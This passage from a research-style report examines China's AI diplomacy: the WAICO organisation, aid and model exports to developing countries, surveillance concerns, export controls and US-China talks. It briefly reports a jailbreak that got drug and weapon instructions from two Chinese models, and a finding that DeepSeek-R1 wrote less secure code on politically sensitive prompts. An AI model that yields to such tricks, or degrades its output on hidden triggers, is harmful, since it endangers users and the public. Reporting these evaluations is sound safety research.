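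Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the others signed through their embassies in Beijing. Vietnam's signatory was a chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy in the ambassador's absence.

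That makes 37. On 9 November the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, Xinhua reported, without naming the additional country. It presumably signed between August and early November. Guo's figure means that countries could still become founding members after the July ceremony.

A government that signs a treaty usually still has to approve it under its own law before the treaty binds it. The National People's Congress Standing Committee, China's permanent legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November, and Guo said that China was the first country to do so. On 18 November, Russia published a government decree accepting the agreement. Vesti, a Russian state news site, reported that the decree requires the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. This suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the original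 text and records who has approved it.

WAICO was not yet a working organisation in November 2026, when Guo was still talking about the preparatory process and about getting the organisation running. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) had announced its creation in July, and Xi called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development".

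### What the agreement provides

The Foreign Ministry calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. "Independent" means it is not part of the UN. The World Health Organization also has its own members and budget, but a formal agreement ties it to the UN, and it reports to a UN council. WAICO's members have only a general intention to cooperate with the UN. They will "explore" cooperation with it and other organisations, according to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that Yicai republished three days after the signing.

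CCTV listed three priorities for WAICO. WAICO will begin with capacity-building, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage them to work together on industrial projects and open-source software. Third, it will support the UN, partly by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact, the digital part of the 2024 Pact for the Future.

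The matchmaking could matter most commercially. A government that wanted an AI system for its hospitals might bring its requirements to WAICO and meet possible suppliers there. Many of them would probably be Chinese, because China has by far the most to supply of the members. The buyer might still benefit by getting a cheaper system sooner. But an organisation that advises governments on AI policy and also introduces them to vendors would need rules on conflicts of interest, and no such rules appear in the official accounts.

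The RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, puts more weight on technical standards. Its summary, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), lists harmonising standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open source as WAICO's main functions. This would fit the Cyberspace Administration's plan for AI agents that can communicate across borders. If WAICO's members adopted a standard that Chinese companies already met, competitors would have to adapt their products to sell in those countries. CCTV did not mention standards, so it is hard to tell how much of WAICO's work will involve them.

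On the evidence so far, WAICO belongs almost entirely to the development strand of China's AI diplomacy, with a smaller place for safety. The Foreign Ministry's summary says the agreement aims for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and RCC lists safe and trustworthy AI among the objectives. But none of these accounts says that WAICO will test frontier models, investigate accidents or warn members of an emergency. Xi called for early warning and emergency response the day after the signing, and the new organisation would have been an obvious place for them.

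WAICO also seems to demand little of its members. CCTV said that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. That assurance is useful to a government that wants to keep buying American chips and software. Russia apparently does not expect WAICO to have the power to make decisions that bind it. Russian law requires parliament to ratify any treaty that gives an international organisation such power, but the cabinet accepted this one by decree.

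The public descriptions of WAICO leave out most of what would show who controls it. CCTV said that the agreement sets out the organisation's structure, decision-making procedure and membership rules, but did not describe them. China's legislature published its approval as a single sentence, without the treaty attached. The official accounts do not specify which bodies WAICO will have, who will lead it, how members will vote, who will fund it, or how many countries must approve the treaty before it takes effect.

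China's influence over WAICO would depend mainly on voting rules and money. CCTV's reference to "sovereign equality" suggests that each country would have one vote, but not all Chinese-led organisations work that way. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2015, votes depend mainly on how much capital a member holds. China has just over a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions. Equal votes in WAICO would count for less if China paid most of the budget and the staff depended on China for their programmes.

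### Who has signed

| Region | Signed 16 July | Signed 30–31 July | Members identified by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | – | China |
| Rest of Asia | 12 | 3 | Brunei, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10 | 3 | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | 3 | 1 | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1 | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Venezuela |
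| Total | 29 | 8 | 22 |

The table combines the lists from the Foreign Ministry, Reuters, RCC and Fudan University, and assumes that Reuters did not count China among its twelve Asian countries. The biggest gap is in Africa. About a third of WAICO's members are African, but neither the Foreign Ministry nor Reuters named any of the ten African countries that signed on 16 July.

The 22 named countries have about a third of the world's population, though more than half of those people live in China. Most are middle-income, but they range from oil-rich Brunei to Sudan and Togo, which are among the world's poorest. Their AI industries are even more unequal. Only China has companies that compete near the frontier. Russia has its own large models, and developers in Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have worked on models for local languages. Kazakhstan also has a minister for AI. For most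 of the others, AI policy mainly concerns technology they buy or download from abroad.

Many of WAICO's members already work with China in other groups. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led by China and Russia, had ten members in 2025, and nine of them have joined WAICO. These lists do not name the tenth, India, although it belongs to BRICS alongside WAICO's members Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran and Russia. Its absence would be a serious gap, because India is the most populous developing country, has a large technology industry and hosted the global AI summit in February 2026.

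Western countries have stayed out of the organisation. Reuters' figures imply that the first group of signatories included at most one unnamed country from Europe or the Americas, and none of the eight later signatories is Western. The first group therefore included at most one of Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, and probably none.

The United States has given general reasons that would rule out joining China's organisation. Kratsios has objected to global governance of AI, and, as Basu notes, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan makes it American policy to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies". The motives of developing countries that have not signed are harder to judge. Basu argued in May 2026 that such countries are wary of ideological disputes and want to deal with China, the European Union and the United States at the same time. He also wrote that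 they had not backed China's proposed new institutions. That changed for more than thirty countries when they signed in July, but most developing countries still have not joined. Some may be waiting to learn what membership would require of them and what they would gain.

WAICO's membership overlaps little with the group of countries that discuss frontier AI with the West. Of its 22 named members, only Brazil, China and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration. China belongs to both groups, so it could take the concerns of one to the other. It could also tell each group what it wanted to hear, and few other governments would be in a position to compare the two messages.

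### Claims for and against WAICO

Guterres told the Shanghai conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of the initiative Xi announced in 2023, according to Xinhua. This is partly right, since WAICO is the first intergovernmental organisation to come out of the initiative. But in 2023 China wanted to discuss an institution within the UN, and it then created WAICO outside the UN, with a headquarters in Shanghai and a treaty that China probably holds itself.

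In the same speech Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The UN's Global Dialogue comes closer to that than WAICO does. China insists that any country can join WAICO, but about four-fifths of the UN's 193 members had not done so by November. Guterres's presence at the signing helped China present WAICO as a partner of the UN, although WAICO is not part of the UN system. Guterres also had his own reasons to welcome a major power that spoke well of the UN, because the United States was rejecting the UN's role in AI.

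Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, went further, saying that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. As the leader of a founding member, he has an interest in its success. Still, his support is a reminder that some governments see the organisation as an opportunity for themselves, not just a favour to China.

Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France started and which now works under the OECD. Her reading explains why China would want a separate organisation when it already has the UN and the Group of Friends. In WAICO, China can set the agenda from the start and leave out subjects on which Western governments usually press it, such as surveillance. But countries can belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership, as Brazil and Serbia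 do.

Schaefer thinks China's offer is attractive because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules made by others. But she wanted to see a broader range of members before concluding that WAICO was gaining support. The eight countries that signed at the end of July widened the range only slightly. Vietnam and Tanzania are sizeable additions, and Georgia has an association agreement with the European Union, but none of the eight is a major AI developer or a rich democracy.

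Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. This is plausible because the organisation's third priority concerns the UN, and governments that work together in one forum often support each other in another. Members such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia already side with China in many UN disputes.

Even so, 38 countries are far short of a majority in the General Assembly. The Group of 77, a caucus of developing countries that often negotiates jointly with China, is much larger, with more than 130 members. WAICO would help China most in settings such as talks on technical standards, where a small, prepared group can shape a text before the others have read it. Joint proposals in WAICO's name, or members changing their votes after joining, would be good evidence for Basu's prediction, but neither could have happened yet because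 the organisation has not started work.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, made a different objection in late 2025. He was responding to an opinion article in *Nature* that praised China's AI regulation and urged other governments to join WAICO. Colville expected the organisation to resemble the cooperation schemes China had already set up through the UN, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. He regards those schemes as ways to export Chinese AI products and Chinese ideas about governing them. He also mentioned a network for Southeast Asia run by the provincial government of Guangxi, in southern China.

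He also questioned whether China is qualified to lead. Colville's team used a simple, well-known trick to get instructions for making drugs and weapons from two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI had long since blocked the same trick, and it closed the team's accounts after one attempt. The test is fair evidence against the assumption that strict regulation has produced safe models. It is less relevant to WAICO, which will not regulate Chinese companies, and the models tested are now more than a year old. A country that joins for training or cheaper computing may not care much whether China has the safest chatbots, though it would have more reason to care if WAICO began to recommend particular models to its members.

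### Earlier Chinese organisations

Schaefer also says that China's previous attempts to set up organisations for governing technology have not been very successful. The best known is the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration and the province of Zhejiang first held in Wuzhen in November 2014. On the last night, the organisers slipped a draft declaration under delegates' hotel room doors, asking them to endorse respect for each country's "internet sovereignty". The organisers dropped it after some delegates objected.

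Attendance improved after Xi spoke at the conference in 2015, and the heads of Apple and Google came in 2017. But the foreign executives came mainly because China was a huge market, not because their companies or governments accepted China's ideas about the internet. In 2022 China turned the conference into a permanent international organisation based in Beijing. Its members are companies, associations, research institutes and individuals, so it cannot commit governments to anything.

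WAICO starts from a stronger position than China's effort in Wuzhen did. Its members are governments, and they had time to consider the agreement before signing it. The agreement is also easier to accept because WAICO emphasises training and technology more than sovereignty, whereas in Wuzhen China wanted foreign guests to endorse a principle that many of them opposed. Developing countries also want help with AI more urgently than they wanted a new way to govern the internet.

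Two other China-led organisations attracted very different members. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank began with 57 founding members, including Britain, France and Germany, although the United States had discouraged its allies from joining. The International Organization for Mediation, which China launched in Hong Kong in May 2025 to help settle disputes, attracted about thirty signatories at first, nearly all of them developing countries. The mediation body opened within five months, so WAICO could also begin work quickly. But WAICO's membership looks much more like the mediation body's than the bank's. European governments joined the bank because it had money to lend and their companies could compete for the contracts, whereas China has not yet said how much money WAICO will have.

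## What does China offer developing countries, and how have they responded?

China gives developing countries a modest amount of AI training and equipment, and its companies sell them far more. The companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Developing countries have taken up much of this, but many also buy from American companies. They have been more willing to use Chinese technology than to endorse China's views on how states should govern it.

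### Pledges and deliveries

Xi announced the latest aid at WAIC in July 2026. China will provide 5,000 training places over five years, work with six regional groupings to develop centres for applying AI, and promote a weather-warning system called MAZU in 30 countries, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). The groupings are BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and CELAC, which brings together Latin American and Caribbean countries. Together they include most of the developing world, though not Bangladesh, Sri Lanka or the Pacific islands.

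The training pledge is small and works out at 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each member of the Group of 77. That could make a real difference to a ministry in Togo with a handful of AI specialists, but hardly any to Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people. The places may also vary a lot in value. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (Yan 闫, 2026), an opinion piece on a Chinese state website, calls them "training and seminar opportunities", so a short seminar might count the same as a long course.

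China had made a similar promise in September 2024, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented an AI capacity-building plan at the United Nations in New York. He offered cooperation on infrastructure, datasets and models, but the main numerical target was ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. China has since held workshops for foreign officials in Shanghai and Beijing.

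Some of the centres also predate Xi's speech. The BRICS centre in Shanghai had been open for eighteen months when he promised one for BRICS, so he may have meant an expansion. Basu says this centre and the one for Laos are meant to help build AI infrastructure and train people. Guangxi's network for ASEAN was already running too. The province's Party secretary wrote in 2025 that it would have a central role in AI cooperation with Southeast Asia, according to the China Media Project.

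| Offer | Promise | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building plan (September 2024) | Ten courses and seminars by the end of 2025 | Workshops in Shanghai and Beijing |
| BRICS centre, Shanghai | Infrastructure and training | Open since January 2025 |
| China–Laos centre | Infrastructure and training | Set up by May 2026 |
| Training places (July 2026) | 5,000 over five years | Runs until 2031 |
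| Application centres (July 2026) | Six regional groupings | BRICS centre and ASEAN network already existed |
| MAZU (July 2026) | 30 countries | Two versions handed to Djibouti, the second not yet running in July 2026 |

MAZU is the easiest of these to check because it involves physical equipment. The system combines data from China's Fengyun weather satellites with AI forecasting models to produce warnings for the public. In July 2025, China donated a first version to Djibouti, a small country on the Red Sea, to warn of several kinds of hazard in urban areas. Feng and Zhang (2026) reported in *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that China's weather agency handed over a second version in July 2026, a terminal with its own weather chip and forecasting model.

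The new version divides the country into squares three kilometres across instead of nine. The smaller squares matter for flash floods because a storm can soak one district and miss the next. The system forecasts up to three days ahead and updates every six hours. China expected it to begin operating by the end of 2026.

China paid for the first version, and Djibouti seems to have received the second free as well. The forecasting model runs on a terminal in Djibouti, so local authorities should be able to issue warnings without asking anyone in China, though they will probably still rely on China for satellite data, repairs and new software. Feng and Zhang give no figures for how accurate the first version's warnings were during its year in use, and they don't say who will pay for maintenance. Djibouti has good reasons not to depend on one supplier's forecasts. It already deals with both China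 and the United States on a much more sensitive matter, since it hosts military bases for both.

### Networks and data centres

China's commercial offer is older and larger than its aid. Under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, Chinese companies have built mobile networks, data centres and camera systems abroad since the mid-2010s. Basu lists 5G networks and facial recognition among the exports, which have gone to Europe as well as Asia, Africa and Latin America. By a common estimate, Huawei built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks. AI services now run over these networks, although the networks did not involve AI when Huawei built them. A government that already employs Huawei's engineers can easily add the company's cloud services.

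A typical project starts when a government wants a data centre but cannot borrow cheaply. A Chinese company proposes a design, and the Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank, lends the money at a low rate on condition that a Chinese contractor does the work. The company builds the centre, trains local staff and often stays on to maintain it. The government owns the centre and repays the loan.

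In April 2019 Kenya signed a contract with Huawei worth 17.5 billion shillings, then about $170 million, for a data centre and "smart city" equipment at Konza, a planned technology town outside Nairobi. The money came from a low-interest Chinese loan, which Kenyan taxpayers will eventually repay. A Kenyan state agency, the Konza Technopolis Development Authority, runs the centre and sells hosting and cloud services to ministries and companies. Before that, ministries had to keep servers in their own buildings or rent space from private companies.

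Kenya thus controls who uses the centre and where its data stays, but it needs Huawei for spare parts and expertise. It has also looked for a second supplier. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42 announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya. The main project was a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, which G42 and its partners would build to run Microsoft's cloud. Kenya would not need a loan like the one for Konza, but the government would have less control, since Kenyans would be renting capacity in a centre designed around a foreign company's services.

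China is less able to supply the chips for such centres. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Production has presumably grown, but so has Chinese demand. A country that wants a large AI data centre soon will therefore usually look for Nvidia chips, even if it runs Chinese models on them.

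### Open-weight models

Models are much easier for China to share, because another copy costs the developer almost nothing. A university in Tashkent can train a Chinese open-weight model further on Uzbek texts without paying the developer. Azamat Karamatov, who heads IT Park Uzbekistan, a hub for technology companies, told Feng and Zhang that open models help start-ups and universities to "solve local challenges". He was a guest at the Shanghai conference, but many developers with no such connection also choose Chinese open models.

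Chinese models are also cheap to use online. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens produced by its new Kimi K3 model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune magazine figures cited by Feng and Zhang. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. A public health chatbot that produced a billion tokens a year would cost $15,000 with the Chinese model and $50,000 with the American one, excluding the charge for processing users' questions. The gap is often wider for African and Asian languages, because models tend to break them into more tokens than English.

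Running a model locally is not always cheaper than paying a provider by the token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even in a compressed format. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a ministry would need ten of them just to load the model, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A local copy makes sense for heavy use or confidential records, but for light use the ministry would do better to pay by the token. Chinese companies also publish much smaller models that a clinic or a school could afford to host, some of which run on a laptop.

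Figures on adoption are patchy. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found in November 2025 that Chinese models accounted for about 17 per cent of open-model downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American ones. Downloads indicate interest, but not where people use a model or whether they keep using it. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek's chatbot two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's share was highest, at around half of users, in countries such as Belarus and Cuba, where American services are restricted or unavailable. In several African countries it was a little over a tenth. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and its estimates predate Kimi K3, but they suggest that Chinese chatbots had gained some users in Africa without displacing American ones.

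China may not remain this generous. Schaefer notes in the DigiChina forum that larger models cost more to train, which gives Chinese companies a growing reason to keep their best models closed and charge for them. For now, she thinks, Beijing sees a one-time opportunity because the United States offers few cheap, open alternatives.

### Surveillance, spying and censorship

There is strong evidence that Chinese companies have sold AI surveillance technology widely. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found in 2019 that they had supplied it to 63 countries, and that Huawei alone had supplied at least 50. American companies had supplied 32. Most of these systems have ordinary uses such as catching thieves and managing traffic. But in August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees in Uganda and Zambia had personally helped officials spy on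 political opponents. According to the report, employees in Uganda helped the police get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician. Huawei denied the report. The newspaper found no evidence that the Chinese government had ordered the spying or that Huawei's executives in China knew of it.

Defenders of the trade reply that buyers decide how to use the equipment and that a Ugandan government without Huawei would have found another supplier. This is plausible, because Israeli and European companies sell spyware too. Basu, who is critical of China, also thinks controls on information have spread mainly for domestic political reasons, rather than because governments copied China. Still, a supplier does more than sell a product when its staff help the police read a politician's messages.

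The evidence is weaker for claims about backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system that the supplier or its government can use. Basu mentions them as allegations. The best-known case concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China called the report absurd, African Union leaders played it down, and nobody published a technical investigation that would settle the matter. Chinese officials often point out that America has done the same kind of thing. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted shipments of American network equipment and planted surveillance devices in them. This gives African governments reason to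 inspect every supplier's equipment, including Huawei's.

Open-weight models carry less risk of this kind. A file of weights cannot send data anywhere by itself, and a government can run the model on computers with no internet connection. Bad behaviour in certain circumstances is harder to rule out. The American security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned a subject that is politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. A programmer using the model would be unlikely to notice the problem, which CrowdStrike thought was probably an accidental result of the model's political training, not sabotage.

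Political censorship in Chinese models is well documented. The China Media Project says its tests have repeatedly found Chinese models suppressing criticism of the Party. In September 2025 CAISI, an American government testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI has an interest in unfavourable results, but it tested downloaded weights, so the bias came from the models and not only from filters on DeepSeek's website. Basu warns that a Chinese model might censor material about the right to protest wherever people use the model, which would matter to a teacher or journalist in a country with contested elections.

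Supporters of open weights point out that users can change a downloaded model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors. The retraining worked, but it required experts to identify the subjects and tens of thousands of example questions. A small ministry would find this difficult without help. It would also correct only the biases it thought to look for, and might well miss one about its own border dispute with a neighbour that owes China money. Users who can only reach a model through its developer's website cannot retrain it at all.

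Dependence is harder to measure, and it varies with what a country has bought from China. Yan welcomes it, writing that China is "actively weaving a web of mutual dependence". If DeepSeek closed, a hospital using its online service would lose access that day, while one with a downloaded copy could keep using the ageing model for years. Replacing Huawei equipment throughout a national network would take years and be expensive, as Britain found after it ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2020.

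Supporters of the Chinese offer compare it with a poor country's alternatives. Western equipment and models usually cost more, and a government that cannot afford them must choose between a Chinese system and none. Relying on an American cloud service would also create dependence, so China is not uniquely dangerous as a supplier. But a buyer could still ask for better terms, such as control of its own data, independent security checks and a contract that lets it change suppliers.

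### China's own export controls

Yan contrasts Chinese openness with Western restriction and compares AI to nuclear technology, arguing that the nuclear powers used safety and non-proliferation as pretexts to keep it from other countries. This account is incomplete, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty also promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. But the comparison helps explain why people in developing countries may be suspicious when rich countries propose limits on AI.

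Three months after Yan's article, China proposed export limits of its own. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that 23 of the 40 additions are AI technologies, ranging from large models to agents. The rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

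China would ban some exports outright. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), these include the core technology of large models trained on China's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government affairs. Developing countries have little reason to want most of these technologies.

The rules for restricted models would affect them more. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Guangzhou magazine, explains that the core technology of a large model would come under the controls if it met any one of three tests:

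- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Separate tests apply to agents. Technology that lets an agent split a job into at least 20 steps would qualify if it also met accuracy targets. A system in which at least 60 agents work together at once would also qualify if it was fast and consistent enough.

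China left two large gaps in the controls on purpose. The first is for technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but by Rong's reading only ERNIE would face restrictions, because Baidu has not published it. DeepSeek has published all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and counts as one of the top ten. The second gap is for online services. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), people abroad could keep using any Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model.

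Under the draft, Kazakhstan's tax office could send questions to ERNIE 5.0 on Baidu's servers without a licence, but Baidu would need one to install the model on the tax office's own computers. The draft therefore requires no licence for the arrangement that lets the supplier keep the most control and see the most data. A government worried about sovereignty would prefer the reverse, though it could still choose an open model instead.

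The open-source exemption is also limited, because it protects a model only after its developer has decided to publish it. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. On 22 October, a social media account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). The announcement was good news for the two companies' existing users around the world, but it also suggests that the government now expects a say before a company releases a model openly.

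China's Commerce Ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that it wants to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and alter malicious software on their own. It promises simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. The proposed revision to export controls is routine and does not target any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. But before the draft appeared, Chinese companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls could slow the spread of their technology abroad (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*).

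The draft resembles an American rule that China opposed. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Like the Chinese draft, the rule exempted open-weight models, but it also capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration cancelled it that May, before companies had to comply. China has now accepted the principle that a government may keep its most powerful closed models from foreign buyers for security reasons.

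Little changes at first for users in developing countries. They keep what they have already downloaded, and the draft rules allow further downloads. But Xi's promise of openness now depends on Chinese officials' decisions about each model. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules take effect.

### The American package

The United States has begun to offer a complete alternative. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips to applications.

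President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote such exports in July 2025. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the programme's rollout as delayed and at times confused. Groups of companies submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On 16 November the department chose 33 groups. It renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after the administration's term "super intelligence".

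Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that each group had to offer hardware, data handling, models, security and applications together. American diplomats will present these packages to foreign governments as options. If a government chooses one, the sellers get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. Faster reviews matter because many buyers need American permission for advanced chips. Washington can therefore offer quick access to chips it would otherwise hold back, while China has fewer chips to offer.

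Like Xi's pledges, the list of 33 groups does not show that anything has been delivered. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (IANS, 2026) notes that the companies have won government help with selling, not contracts. Only 19 companies lead the 33 groups, and they include Microsoft and IBM, which foreign governments already knew well. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had already warned that the programme should serve national strategy instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. A sale to a rich Gulf state that already planned to buy American chips would not take any business from Huawei.

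A full package also suits few poor countries. Laos may need a translation model and some servers, but not a complete set of American products from chips to chatbots. The Commerce Department seems to have recognised this, because on 30 November it planned to open a second route for groups formed around a single deal, which need to supply only the parts the buyer wants.

The American offer also has political terms. The International Trade Administration said in a statement that the offer is meant to make the world's AI infrastructure rest on "American technology, standards, and values", and that it is for "trusted partners". The administration can decide who counts as trusted. China attaches fewer explicit conditions to its offer, though a government that recognised Taiwan would be unlikely to get a training place.

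### What developing countries want

Most of these governments want suppliers to compete for their business. They have little money for AI, and Guterres said in Shanghai that developing countries receive very little of the world's AI investment. A government in that position benefits from having a second offer, even one it never intends to accept.

Countries that join WAICO, China's AI organisation, can still buy American technology. Kazakhstan, a founding member, has Chinese cameras watching over its cities, but researchers at Nazarbayev University built its best-known language model, KazLLM, on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The state's Alem.cloud supercomputer, set up with help from the Emirati company Presight and opened in July 2025, uses Nvidia H200 chips. It lets Kazakh researchers do work at home that they would otherwise do on foreign clouds. In November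 2025 Kazakhstan also announced a $2 billion agreement with Nvidia. Because the chips need American approval, Washington has more influence than Beijing over this part of Kazakhstan's AI.

At WAIC, President Tokayev said that no country should remain merely a consumer of AI and that every state should be able to develop its own digital infrastructure, China Daily reported. He was praising China's new organisation, but his argument applies equally to dependence on Chinese suppliers. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, told the same audience that he wanted an open, "multi-aligned" system in which countries could work across political divisions. His request is notable because Cambodia is one of China's closest partners in Southeast Asia.

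Malaysia has found that buying technology from both China and the West can be awkward. Its first 5G network uses equipment from Ericsson of Sweden, while the operator of the second chose the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Its data centres are full of Nvidia chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would also install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips and run DeepSeek on them. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using those chips anywhere in the world might break American export rules. The minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei within a day, and the trade ministry said the project was a private company's, not the government's.

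Models are easier to obtain than chips, since nobody needs a licence to download one. India has a disputed border with China and banned TikTok in 2020, yet its technology minister said in January 2025 that India would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers to keep users' data in the country. Developers of national models also switch between foreign base models. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on models from Google and Meta, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore is rich, but anyone in the region can use the model. A national model still inherits some of the behaviour of its foreign base model, but its developers can test it, retrain it and switch to a better base model when one appears.

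Buying Chinese products is not clear evidence that a country supports China politically. Basu observes that developing countries use Chinese products selectively and attend Chinese seminars without adopting China's politics. He says many are willing to consider China's emphasis on the state and public order but also see value in human rights safeguards. He expects them to resist complete alignment with China because they did so over internet governance, where a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy failed to win most of them over.

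## What have China and the United States agreed on AI risk?

The Chinese and American governments have agreed to talk about AI risk and to warn each other of AI incidents, while their companies compete for customers in developing countries. The two governments have also said that people should control nuclear and other major military decisions. They have not agreed on any limit to what civilian developers may build, any shared safety test or any way to check on each other. The main agreement is a few sentences that each government published separately after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026.

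### Geneva and the interruption

Xi and Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission.

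The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and what each government was doing about them, and at the meeting they complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese wanted to discuss AI's economic benefits as well as its risks, and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. They also protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, including those on chips, although the Americans had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls.

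Neither side announced a result from the Geneva meeting. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, China said there would be a second round "at an appropriate time", but Biden left office in January 2025 before it took place. The two countries then spent much of the year in a tariff war. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi named AI as an area for cooperation, but they set no date for talks. The next official dialogue on AI came 28 months after the Geneva meeting.

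### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, Stan (2026) was less impressed because the leaders discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing. Relations were also poor. *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (Axios, 2026) listed recent American sanctions on Chinese companies and a memo in which White House science adviser Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

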